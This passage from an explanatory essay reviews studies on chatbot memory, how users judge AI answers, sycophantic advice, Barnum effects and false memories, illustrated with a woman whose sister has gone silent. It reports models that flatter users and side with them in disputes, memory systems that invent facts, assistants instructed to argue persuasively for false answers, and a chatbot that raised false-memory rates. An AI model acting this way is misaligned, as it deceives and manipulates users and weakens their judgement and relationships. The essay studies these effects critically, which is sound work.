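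Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, call this over-personalisation and divide it into three kinds: bringing up irrelevant facts, repeating the same facts in reply to different questions, and sycophancy. They wrote 1,700 test items based on long conversations involving 20 speakers. One question was about the difference between the web protocols HTTP and HTTPS, while the stored notes were about cooking and kitchen tools. They tested six models, each without memory and with four memory systems.

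Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2 to 61.1 per cent. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, scored out of 100.

| Test | Without memory | With memory, depending on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving personal facts out of replies to unrelated questions | 99.9 | 38.0 to 77.6 |
| Not simply taking the user's side in a moral or social dilemma | 83.4 | 43.4 to 51.0 |
| Not agreeing that the user had said something they never said | 68.5 | 22.2 to 26.8 |
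| Overall | 83.1 | 40.5 to 56.0 |

The first row slightly exaggerates the problem. A model without notes can't force one into a reply, so its near-perfect score is expected, and adding memory could only lower it. The second row is better evidence, because a model without notes can still take the user's side, but did so far less than models with notes. It is also the result closest to a question about an absent sister.

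Hu and colleagues found two likely causes. The memory systems retrieved entries even when none was relevant to the question. The models then gave the notes, on average, more than twice as much attention per word-piece as the question. Attention is a number inside the model that controls how much one part of the text contributes to the processing of another. High attention to the notes is consistent with their having caused the bad replies, but doesn't prove it.

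Better filtering helps only partly. The researchers tried five methods that check or condense the retrieved notes before the model replies. With GPT-4o-mini, the more effective methods raised the score by up to 20 per cent but often made the model worse at recalling facts that users wanted it to remember, by up to 8.5 per cent. The others preserved recall but raised the score by at most 6.7 per cent. The test is limited because it used single invented questions and language models scored many of the replies. Still, MemOS, which saved the most facts in HaluMem, roughly halved GPT-4o-mini's overall score in this test, which suggests that saving more facts may also lead to more of them intruding on replies.

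### Invented facts about the user

Gadzhiev and Kislov argue in *Synthius-Mem* (2026) that the most damaging error a memory system can make is to invent something the user never disclosed, such as a sister, a change of job or an emotional reaction. They reason that a memory system is a model of one particular person, and that people accept a program not knowing something about them but don't accept fabrication. They offer no user study to support this. They also think any test of memory should include questions with false premises, because a test without them rewards guessing, as most tests of chatbots do.

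The Synthius-Mem paper explains how a chatbot's memory can lead it to invent facts. Many memory systems search past conversations for the passages most similar to the question and always return a fixed number of them, however poor the match. If someone without a brother asks what her brother does for a living, the model may receive three passages about other relatives' jobs and make up an answer from them. Synthius-Mem instead stores separate facts under headings such as biography, work and social circle. If it finds nothing about a brother, it returns an empty result, which signals that the model should not answer.

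Gadzhiev and Kislov report that their own product, Synthius-Mem, handled 440 of 442 false-premise questions correctly (99.55 per cent) in a test they ran themselves. Their comparison with simpler methods also shows that such a score means little by itself.

| What the model could read | False-premise questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from Synthius-Mem | 99.6% | 94.4% |
| The whole conversation history | 87.8% | 85.5% |
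| The three most similar past conversations | 95.9% | 57.7% |
| The last 20 turns | 96.5% | 31.3% |
| A running summary and the latest messages | 97.7% | 27.9% |

Gadzhiev and Kislov point out that the methods in the last two rows did well on false premises because they gave the model so little information that it usually declined to answer. The model with the whole history answered far more questions correctly overall, but it was somewhat more likely to accept a false premise when a question had no answer.

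Recording a user's suspicion as fact is probably a worse error than inventing a sister, because she is much less likely to notice it. She would spot an invented sister immediately, but the saved suspicion agrees with what she already fears. Synthius-Mem's safeguard wouldn't catch this error either, because once the software has saved "Sister is angry about the will", a search for the sister's mood no longer comes back empty. The product also stores inferences of its own, including personality scores such as "Openness: 85/100", and its developers acknowledge that nobody has yet checked these against standard questionnaires.

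### More of the same person's account

Even if the software made none of these errors and the chatbot had accurate, dated notes of everything the woman had typed for a year, it would have much more information about her but only the woman's descriptions of her sister. Its answer still couldn't contain more information about the sister than the text in its context and its general knowledge provide.

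Repetition can make this record look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose the woman would call her sister angry with a probability of 0.8 if her sister were angry, and 0.4 if her sister weren't. If both were equally likely beforehand, her saying it once makes the odds that her sister is angry 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. If she says it in ten conversations and the chatbot counts each statement as new evidence, the odds become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. But she is expressing the same belief each time, so if nothing new has happened, the probability is still 67 per cent.

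The problem is worse if the belief came from the chatbot. In May it might tell a user that her sister is angry about the will, and the memory feature might save this. In June the chatbot bases its advice on that note. By July the user may be describing her sister's anger as something she has always known, and the software saves that too. The notes are now consistent with one another, although no one has heard from the sister. A therapist can also form a wrong idea early on, but a good case formulation is a hypothesis that the therapist expects to test, whereas nothing in the saved note "Sister is angry about the will" marks it as a guess.

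Connected apps are a partial exception, because an inbox contains other people's words. If the sister emailed in March to say she was glad the woman was getting the house, a chatbot with access to Gmail might find that email. It would be evidence from the sister herself, though limited to what she chose to write to the woman. Software can also misread such records. Venkatachary gives the example of a man who buys heavy metal tickets for his brother's birthday and then gets suggestions for heavy metal concerts himself.

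### What memory is good for

The most obvious gain is convenience. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* promises "less re-explaining". This matters more for someone in the woman's position than for someone planning a conference, because she wouldn't have to explain that her father had died every time she wanted help with a letter to the bank. She might also get better answers, since people often leave out details that turn out to be important, and a saved note could supply one she forgot to mention.

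A long record could also show change. If the woman had used the same chatbot when her mother died, it might have a note that her sister went silent then too, which she may not think to mention now. The record could also show that she keeps asking about different people's silences, as a therapist might notice over repeated sessions.

Memory systems handle change badly. In HaluMem, some of the largest drops in performance were on questions about the latest state of something that had changed and questions that required combining several facts. A system that keeps only the first version of what a user tells it will miss how things changed over time, which a long record should show.

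Notes that record the date, the source and the doubt would help, such as "In May, she suspected that her sister was angry about the will." Users can correct notes this way themselves if the product lets them edit entries, and Anthropic says that a change to one of Claude's topics carries over to every later conversation.

The woman can also check whether the notes affect the answers she gets. ChatGPT has a temporary chat that can run without personalisation, Claude has incognito chats, and Gemini can redo a reply without using personal information. She would need to ask the same question several times with the notes and several times without them, because a chatbot's answers vary anyway. If only the replies that use the notes describe her sister as angry, the woman should read the notes next.

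## How well people tell right answers from wrong ones

The woman may learn where a wrong idea came from by reading the notes, but usually she has only the reply and must decide whether to believe it. Calibrated trust means relying on a chatbot's answer more when that answer is reliable and less when it isn't. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

Suppose a woman settling her father's estate asks a chatbot ten factual questions, and it gets seven right. She accepts seven of the answers, but they include at least one wrong answer, and she rejects at least one right one.

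| | She accepts it | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Justified reliance: 4 answers | Underreliance: 3 answers |
| The answer is wrong | Overreliance: 3 answers | Justified doubt: 0 answers |

On average her trust looks perfect, since she accepted seven of the ten answers and seven were right. But she believed all three wrong answers and dismissed three right ones, so she made six mistakes. If she had believed everything, she would have made only three.

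Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations show what users typed next but little about what they believed or later decided. The clearest evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers know the right answers.

### Judging an answer by how it reads

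Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can tell from a chatbot's wording whether its answer is right. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In the main experiments, 301 people in the United States each read 40 answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, which they calculated from each model's output as a probability that users don't normally see.

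They used two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence people state and the share of answers that are right at that level of confidence. Discrimination is the chance that people state more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

The ten answers about the estate show why calibration and discrimination both matter. If the woman gave every answer a 70 per cent chance of being right, her calibration error would be zero, but she would not know which three to doubt. If she gave 90 per cent to each right answer and 60 per cent to each wrong one, her calibration error would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 percentage points, but her discrimination would be perfect, so she would know which answers to check first.

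People did worse than the models on both measures. On the exam questions, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They gave a right answer a higher estimate than a wrong one only 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 75 to 78 per cent for the models' own confidence. So the models' probabilities helped show which answers were likely to be wrong, but their wording didn't convey this. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right, so people may overestimate chatbots less on everyday questions.

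People trusted answers most when they came with long explanations, but those explanations didn't make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People's scores for telling right answers from wrong ones were 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with the shortest replies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

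Wording that expressed doubt worked better. People gave lower estimates when an answer began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. Steyvers believes developers could train chatbots to give such explanations (UC Irvine, 2025). Readers can't count on them yet, because chatbots often state errors without hedging.

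Recognising a doubtful answer also didn't help people find a better one. After reading the model's answer to each exam question, participants chose their own, and 82 per cent of the time they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model was right 39 per cent of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make their choices more accurate.

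### Confidence labels and source links

A chatbot could also display its confidence separately, as a label or a percentage, or link to its sources. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied both approaches in *When Should I Trust This?*, using interviews, a survey and an experiment conducted in 2025. Four of the six researchers were working at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed on what "confident" meant. Some took "85 per cent" as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during a single interview. A person who thinks 85 per cent means "already checked" has no reason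 to check the answer, while a person who takes it as a probability should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong.

The survey covered 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95 per cent were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. Nearly all said they sometimes checked answers, most often by looking online or reading the chatbot's sources, and seldom by asking it how confident it was. Asked where it was important to know that a chatbot was unsure, 79 per cent chose health advice, but only 58 per cent chose advice about relationships and family. People may therefore be less alert to uncertainty in questions like the woman's.

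In the experiment, each of 5,151 people saw a screenshot of one exchange. The exchange was about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was right or wrong. One wrong answer advised watering the snake plant every day, and another gave five times the correct starting dose of the drug. Some screenshots also had a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed.

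People rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the average rating by about the same amount, from 3.62 to 3.77, although the researchers had attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike. The type of indicator made little difference. Several interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but in the experiment people trusted the chatbot less with a percentage than with a "high" or "low" label.

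The researchers then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust no longer depended on which indicator people had seen, and the answer's correctness affected trust far more than any indicator had. Among people who had seen a sign of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong.

These small effects may partly reflect the method. Participants couldn't click on a source or ask a question, saw only one example, and had no decision to make. In other experiments, people had to act on the answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes one in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Source links were associated with less overreliance in that experiment, though they only help if someone reads them.

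Warnings that make people less likely to accept wrong answers can also make them reject right ones. The same review describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic and estimation questions with advice from a model that carried a permanent disclaimer, had its uncertain words highlighted, or only implied the answer. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but the methods generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the model. For example, highlighting uncertain words also made people reject more right answers, according to Warren and colleagues' summary of the study.

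### Trust, warmth and the decision to check

Real users can look things up in another tab. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with access to a chatbot and a button that opened a web search. The researchers prepared the chatbot's first answers so that each person saw three right and three wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited. At the end, participants rated how much they trusted chatbots in general.

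Trusting the chatbot helped participants when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The table shows how the odds of a correct answer changed with an increase of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one who scored higher than five in six of the others.

| An increase in | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | Odds × 1.7 | Odds × 0.7 |
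| Familiarity with the topic | Odds × 1.4 | Odds × 0.6 |
| Belief that the question was hard for the chatbot | Odds × 0.2 | Odds × 2.5 |
| Knowledge of chatbots and AI terms | No clear effect | Odds × 1.5 |

Over all six questions, the benefit and harm of trust roughly cancelled out. If the chatbot were nearly always right, people who trusted it would do better, but that wouldn't mean they could spot its mistakes. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot accepted fewer of its errors but also rejected more of its right answers. People can also rely too little on a chatbot because they overrate themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

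Yazan and colleagues measured trust only after people had used the chatbot, so the experience may have influenced the ratings. They also didn't change anyone's trust experimentally, and trusting people may differ from others in ways that affect their answers.

Whether people checked an answer depended much more on the person than on the answer. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People were no more likely to visit these sites when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look at other sources.

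Visiting more ordinary websites wasn't associated with better answers either. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Many pages say Estonia did so in 2000, but the researchers' answer was France in 2009, because they found that Estonia's law had not called it a human right. Someone who checked the chatbot's answer against one of the pages about Estonia would have found the same mistake. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but they did no better than usual on the questions where they consulted these tools more, so their accuracy may be due to the sort of people they were.

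Half the participants used a warm chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, and the others used a neutral one that gave the same information. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of people agreeing with it were about twice as high if it was warm. Yazan and colleagues consider warmth an important hidden cause of overreliance. But warmth raised agreement with right answers by nearly as much, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance, and its effect across all answers combined wasn't significant either. Nor did it clearly make people less accurate. The experiment gives some reason to be wary of a friendly tone, but it doesn't show that warmth increases agreement with wrong answers more than with right ones.

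### Learning from a chatbot's record

People might learn how far to trust a chatbot by using it repeatedly. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and stated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers told to argue for a particular answer, true or false.

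The third experiment gives the clearest comparison. For the first four questions, each participant's assistant argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. On the fifth question, which participants had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95 per cent, every assistant argued for the wrong answer. A separate group saw only a one-line hint naming the assistant's answer. The table shows how many people gave up their correct answer on the fifth question.

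| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Participants saw the correct answers | Participants didn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, in conversation | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong, in conversation | 21% | 48% |
| Always right, hint only | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong, hint only | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, people relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, they made no clear distinction, since the difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance. But even among people who had correctly learned that their assistant had a perfect record, 67 per cent followed it into an error on a question they had been almost certain about, because they trusted its record and did not judge whether this particular answer was right.

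Four right answers are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because a chatbot that is right half the time will get four in a row right one time in 16. Even ten right answers in a row don't rule out frequent errors. A chatbot that is wrong a fifth of the time will get ten in a row right about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

People were even easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, participants had little confidence in their answer to the fifth question, and the assistant always disagreed with them, whether or not they were right. In the first experiment, where participants saw the correct answers, 95 per cent adopted the assistant's answer if it had always been right before. If it had always been wrong, 61 per cent still did, even though that group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. In the second experiment, without feedback, the figures were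 90 and 89 per cent.

Even without feedback, people sometimes sensed that a claim was false. The early conversations in the third experiment were about questions they felt sure of. In these, they accepted 81 per cent of the true answers that contradicted their own but only 48 per cent of the false ones. Yet this didn't make them more sceptical of the assistant on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

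Across the experiments, people who were 90 per cent sure of a right answer were harder to talk out of it than people who were 50 per cent sure. But 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong, so confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. People who said they had expertise in a subject were no better at resisting persuasion, but people who enjoy thinking hard about problems were slightly better. The assistant tended to be more persuasive when its first message contained flattery, though the researchers didn't vary flattery experimentally.

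The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, and everyone who received advice saw the correct answers. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83 per cent of participants advised by GPT-5 adopted its answer, compared with 50 per cent of those advised by a human. By the last question, GPT-5's figure had risen only to 90 per cent among participants whose adviser had a perfect record, an increase that could be due to chance. It was 55 per cent among those whose adviser had got two answers right and two wrong. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in chatbots and lose it when they see errors, rather than gradually building it up. The third experiment supports this less clearly, because an assistant with a perfect record was much more persuasive when participants knew about the record.

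These percentages don't show how often everyday chatbots mislead people. The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to state falsehoods. When the models argued for a false answer, they abandoned it in only 8 per cent of conversations. A chatbot that makes an ordinary mistake hasn't been told to defend it, and may back down as soon as the user objects. Also, the participants in the first three experiments were students at one American university, who earned nothing for being right and held all five conversations in one session. The comparison between people with and without feedback is more widely useful, because both groups faced assistants with the same instructions.

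### When nobody reveals the answer

The woman can check some of what the chatbot tells her. If it explains how to order a copy of a will, she will find out whether the procedure works. If it says her father left her the house, she can read the will. After checking enough claims, she could form a reasonable idea of how often the chatbot is right about probate. The claims she checks must include some that sound right, because she will miss the convincing mistakes if she looks up only the suspicious ones.

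This record is little help in judging an answer about her sister, whose reasons nobody has published. If ten correct answers about probate make her more willing to believe the eleventh, about anger, she is in much the same position as the people who followed the assistant with the perfect record.

Events may not settle the question either. If the woman follows the advice to wait a month and her sister then rings, she might take this as proof that her sister had been angry and needed time to calm down. But a grieving sister could have rung after a month too. Jones and colleagues note more generally that real outcomes have many causes and that some questions about relationships never get a decisive answer.

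Without the truth to compare it with, she can still use a few cues. If two parts of a reply contradict each other, she has reason to doubt it. In the review of AI advisers, people tended to overrely less when wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent. She can also reject anything that conflicts with what she saw at the funeral. But these cues expose only some errors, because a consistent, confident explanation that fits everything she knows may still be wrong about her sister. After a year of such explanations, she would know the chatbot's style well but not how often it is right about other people's motives.

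## Judging answers about one's own life

People can spot some of a chatbot's mistakes about their own lives without looking anything up. A woman will notice at once if a reply puts her father's funeral in the wrong month or mentions a brother she doesn't have. Someone who asks about the dose of an unfamiliar drug can't spot a mistake this way.

Some evidence suggests that people notice when facts about their own past have been altered. *Self-delivered misinformation*, a study of eyewitness memory, describes an earlier experiment in which people filled in a questionnaire about times they had broken social norms. The researchers secretly changed some of the answers, and participants missed only about 10 per cent of the changes. In similar experiments with photographs, people often failed to notice that researchers had swapped the face they chose for another. But the questionnaire result may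 overstate how well people know their own past, because participants could also have remembered what they had written.

The advantage shrinks when a reply goes beyond what the user knows. "Your sister is angry" is a claim about a motive, "you two have always competed for your father's approval" is a diagnosis of the relationship, and "she'll ring once the estate is settled" is a prediction. The woman can compare all three with what she has seen, but she has already told the chatbot much of that, and it based the claims on what she said. She may never find out whether the first two are true.

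She also has a stake in these answers that she doesn't have in a question about probate, because some of them make her look better than others.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Advice that takes a person's side can change how they see their own quarrels. The main evidence is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The researchers first took 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong, choosing only posts whose readers had blamed the poster. Eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases on average.

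They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the one closest to ordinary use, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as one about excluding someone or interfering in another person's business, and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint of October 2025, one version was told to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The agreeable version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do.

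In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a single reply that either defended or criticised them. They then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were, on a seven-point scale, after a reply that defended the participant than after one that criticised them.

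| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |

The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones, perhaps because people already have a view of a quarrel they have lived through. They were still considerable for a single conversation. The published figures imply that, when asked how far they were in the right, people who talked to the disagreeable version gave themselves about 4.2 out of 7, and the others about 5.2.

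The experiments had no neutral version, so this gap doesn't show how far an agreeable chatbot moves people from where they started. Some or all of the difference could come from the disagreeable chatbot making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the 800 real conflicts, and a participant who had done nothing wrong would have got the more misleading advice from the disagreeable version. Fault is clearer in the four imagined disputes, because the forum's readers had blamed the poster in all of them.

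The researchers measured what people intended to do, not what they did. The closest measure of behaviour was a message participants wrote to the other person in the imagined disputes. Three quarters of those who read a disagreeable reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who read an agreeable one.

Participants' opinions of the chatbot gave them no warning. In the live conversations, they rated the agreeable version's replies 9 per cent higher for quality. They trusted its ability 8 per cent more and its integrity 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair", although its instructions were to defend them whatever they had done. According to the preprint, such remarks were about equally common for the version instructed to condemn them.

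People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written, but the reply had just as much effect on how right they felt. A friendly style made no clear difference to how they judged the conflict.

The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may be why people became less willing to apologise, although the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis and didn't test it separately. For example, "You've been patient, and you deserve an answer" is kind to the woman but leaves her sister almost entirely out.

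### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

A reply can seem perceptive simply because it would fit most people. Psychologists call this the personal validation effect, or the Barnum effect after the showman P. T. Barnum. In the classic demonstration, published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and later handed each a description supposedly based on their answers. Everyone got the same text, and the students generally rated it a good description of themselves.

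Suppose a chatbot tells the woman, "You love your sister, but you've sometimes felt that you carried more than your share." She thinks this is exactly right. Say the sentence would have a 95 per cent chance of fitting if the chatbot understood her family, but would also fit 90 per cent of people who have a sister and have just buried a parent. If she had given a 50 per cent chance that the chatbot understood her family, then by Bayes' rule the good fit should raise that only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51 per cent.

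A specific claim would be a much better test. Suppose the chatbot said that her sister left because a cousin's speech mentioned their father's boat, which the woman had never brought up, and this turned out to be true. If the chance of getting that right was 30 per cent with a good understanding of the family and 1 per cent without, the probability that the chatbot had such an understanding would rise from 50 to 97 per cent. Chatbot replies are harder to judge because they can mix general remarks with details from the user's own messages. Forer's students all read the same text, but the reply to the woman feels personal because it includes details she supplied, such as her father's illness and the nine days of silence.

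Chatbot fortune-telling, popular on Chinese social media, is an extreme case. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) attributes its apparent accuracy largely to the Barnum effect and confirmation bias, as users fit adaptable text to their own circumstances. Users are also more likely to post about an astonishing success than about a dull or wrong prediction, and the platform promotes the posts that attract the most attention. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), another analysis of such posts, found that the most common emotional reaction was surprise that a prediction had matched reality, which appeared in 34 per cent of the posts. Many users took the coincidence as validation and became more invested in the results.

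People can make the same mistake in private. If a chatbot makes 20 predictions about someone's month, and each has a 30 per cent chance of coming true anyway, about six will. A user who remembers those six and forgets the other 14 will think the chatbot can predict the future.

Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, tested people's belief in fictitious predictions about themselves. The 238 participants answered questionnaires about astrology and personality and played a simulated investment game that appeared to analyse their choices. They then read predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. Lee randomly gave half the participants flattering predictions and the other half unflattering ones.

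People rated the flattering predictions as significantly more valid, reliable, useful and personal. Those who believed the astrological and personality predictions also tended to believe the AI's. Thinking style, including how reflective people were, made no significant difference to belief in the predictions, but belief in the paranormal and a positive attitude to AI did. The experiment shows that pleasantness affects how accurate a prediction seems, even when the prediction has no real basis. It included no genuine predictions, so it can't show how well people tell good ones from bad ones.

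If the woman finds "she'll come round, because she knows how much you did for your father" more convincing than "she may stay away for years", that may be partly because she wants the first to be true.

### The missing half of the story

Omissions in a reply are harder to notice than flattery or vagueness, which are visible on the page. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, first published in November 2025 and since revised) tested whether people spot different faults in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture of a social situation with a short description, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some read sound reasoning. For the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail.

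Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how far they would trust the system to make similar judgements. The researchers counted someone as relying on a faulty answer if they missed the error and gave at least one rating of 5 or more.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Missed the error and relied on the answer: main text | The same outcome: appendix |
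|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% (false alarms) | – | – |
| Important step left out | 39.4% | 27.5% | 35 to 42% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% | 11 to 14% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 13.0% | 9 to 12% |

The paper defines the outcome in the last two columns the same way in both places and doesn't explain why the figures differ. The ranges reflect the appendix's separate rates for right and wrong verdicts, but that doesn't explain the difference, since no average of 35 and 42 is 27.5. The exact rates are uncertain, but in both sets of figures, people missed the fault and relied on the answer about twice as often, or more, when the fault was an omission.

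Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by checking it against the picture. To notice an omission, they have to think of something that isn't in the text. Some participants may also have seen the gap but thought the missing step was too obvious to state, or not counted its absence as a "factual or logical error".

People seem to have judged the reasoning partly by its conclusion. When the verdict matched the human annotators' verdict, 31 per cent of participants noticed an omission, compared with 48 per cent when it didn't. But a mismatch also raised false alarms about sound reasoning from 4 to 27 per cent, so it made people more suspicious in general. Participants also reported errors more often when the reasoning used hedges such as "perhaps" (50.4 per cent of cases) than when it used phrases such as "without doubt" (40.5 per cent).

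One-sided accounts typically go wrong by leaving things out. The woman tells the chatbot what she saw and felt, and every sentence may be true. She leaves out some things because they seem irrelevant or embarrassing, such as shouting at her sister before the service. Other things are missing because she never knew them, such as what a cousin told her sister in the car park. The chatbot can build a consistent explanation from the rest, and nothing in it will contradict what she remembers, because her account is all the chatbot had.

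She could fill the first sort of gap if she thought of it, which makes her better placed there than Park and colleagues' participants, who knew nothing about the strangers in the pictures. But she can't fill the second sort, and because she already suspects that her sister is angry, she is likely to agree with the conclusion. In the experiment, agreement was associated with less scrutiny.

Asking another chatbot to look for errors only partly solves the problem. When Park and colleagues asked a model the same general question they had asked people, it detected 31 per cent of the omissions. Telling it to look for a missing premise raised that to 90 per cent, but also raised the share of sound explanations it faulted from a fifth to half. A second chatbot might therefore usefully point out that the account contains nothing from the sister, but it couldn't tell the reader what she would have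 said.

### When the conversation changes the memory

The woman's own memory may change while she talks to the chatbot, and all this assumes that it doesn't. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), people acting as witnesses to a crime answered questions, some of which were misleading. A misleading question includes a false detail as if it were true. For example, "What colour was the robbers' car?" is misleading if the robbers were on foot.

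When a generative chatbot asked the questions, 36.4 per cent of the responses contained false memories, compared with 26.8 per cent for a chatbot with a fixed script and 21.6 per cent for a written survey. The generative chatbot produced nearly three times as many false memories as a control condition, and a week later its rate was still 36.8 per cent. Besides asking questions, it responded to the answers with remarks such as "Your answer is correct."

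A chatbot could ask the woman, "How did your sister look when the will came up at the funeral?" If nobody mentioned the will that day, the question contains a false detail. She might recall a look on her sister's face and, over several conversations, come to connect it with the will. The chatbot would then have altered the memory she needs to judge its answer, and she could no longer rely on that memory to notice the error.

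The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The researchers planned the misleading questions, and memories of a parent's funeral may be harder to distort than memories of a stranger's crime. People can also plant false memories without AI, as the experiment about getting lost in a shopping mall showed. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’* describes a recent full replication, which also asked participants whether they believed the event had happened. The original relied on outside judges to decide who remembered it.

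Questions from a chatbot can also help memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had a chatbot ask mock witnesses a series of brief, systematic questions before a full interview in person. The early questions improved what the witnesses remembered in that interview. Recalling an event soon afterwards can strengthen the memory of it, whoever asks the questions. The two studies differ in many ways, but together they suggest that the wording of the questions matters more than whether a machine asks them. Asking "What happened after the service?" is much less risky than asking how the sister reacted to the will.

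### What users notice and do about it

Regular users know about some of these problems. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support. The study used interviews, group discussions and, for eight participants, a four-week diary. Several participants called the chatbot a "yes-man". Many had written standing instructions against "glazing", slang for flattery, and some asked it to push back or give both sides of an issue.

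They still found the flattery tempting. One woman noticed that the chatbot would tell her she was right whatever she said, and she reminded herself not to "get caught up in that". She thought she could easily have been drawn in if she had been in a worse state. Another participant said the chatbot encouraged her to keep "dissecting every little situation" when she could have moved on much sooner. Vecchione and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people are much worse at recognising an AI's bias when it favours their own views.

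A participant who had moved to the United States suspected that ChatGPT's advice had a Western bias but couldn't tell, because all of their questions were about life in a Western country. Users who have only one chatbot and one point of view can't recognise a bias because they have nothing to compare the answer with.

For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected two weeks of diaries from 24 frequent chatbot users in Britain, most of them young, and then interviewed them. Thirteen worried that the chatbot would give misleading advice or misunderstand their situation, and 12 worried about sycophancy. Most said they judged for themselves whether a reply was valid. One treated the chatbot's opinion as a "data point" to weigh with everything else.

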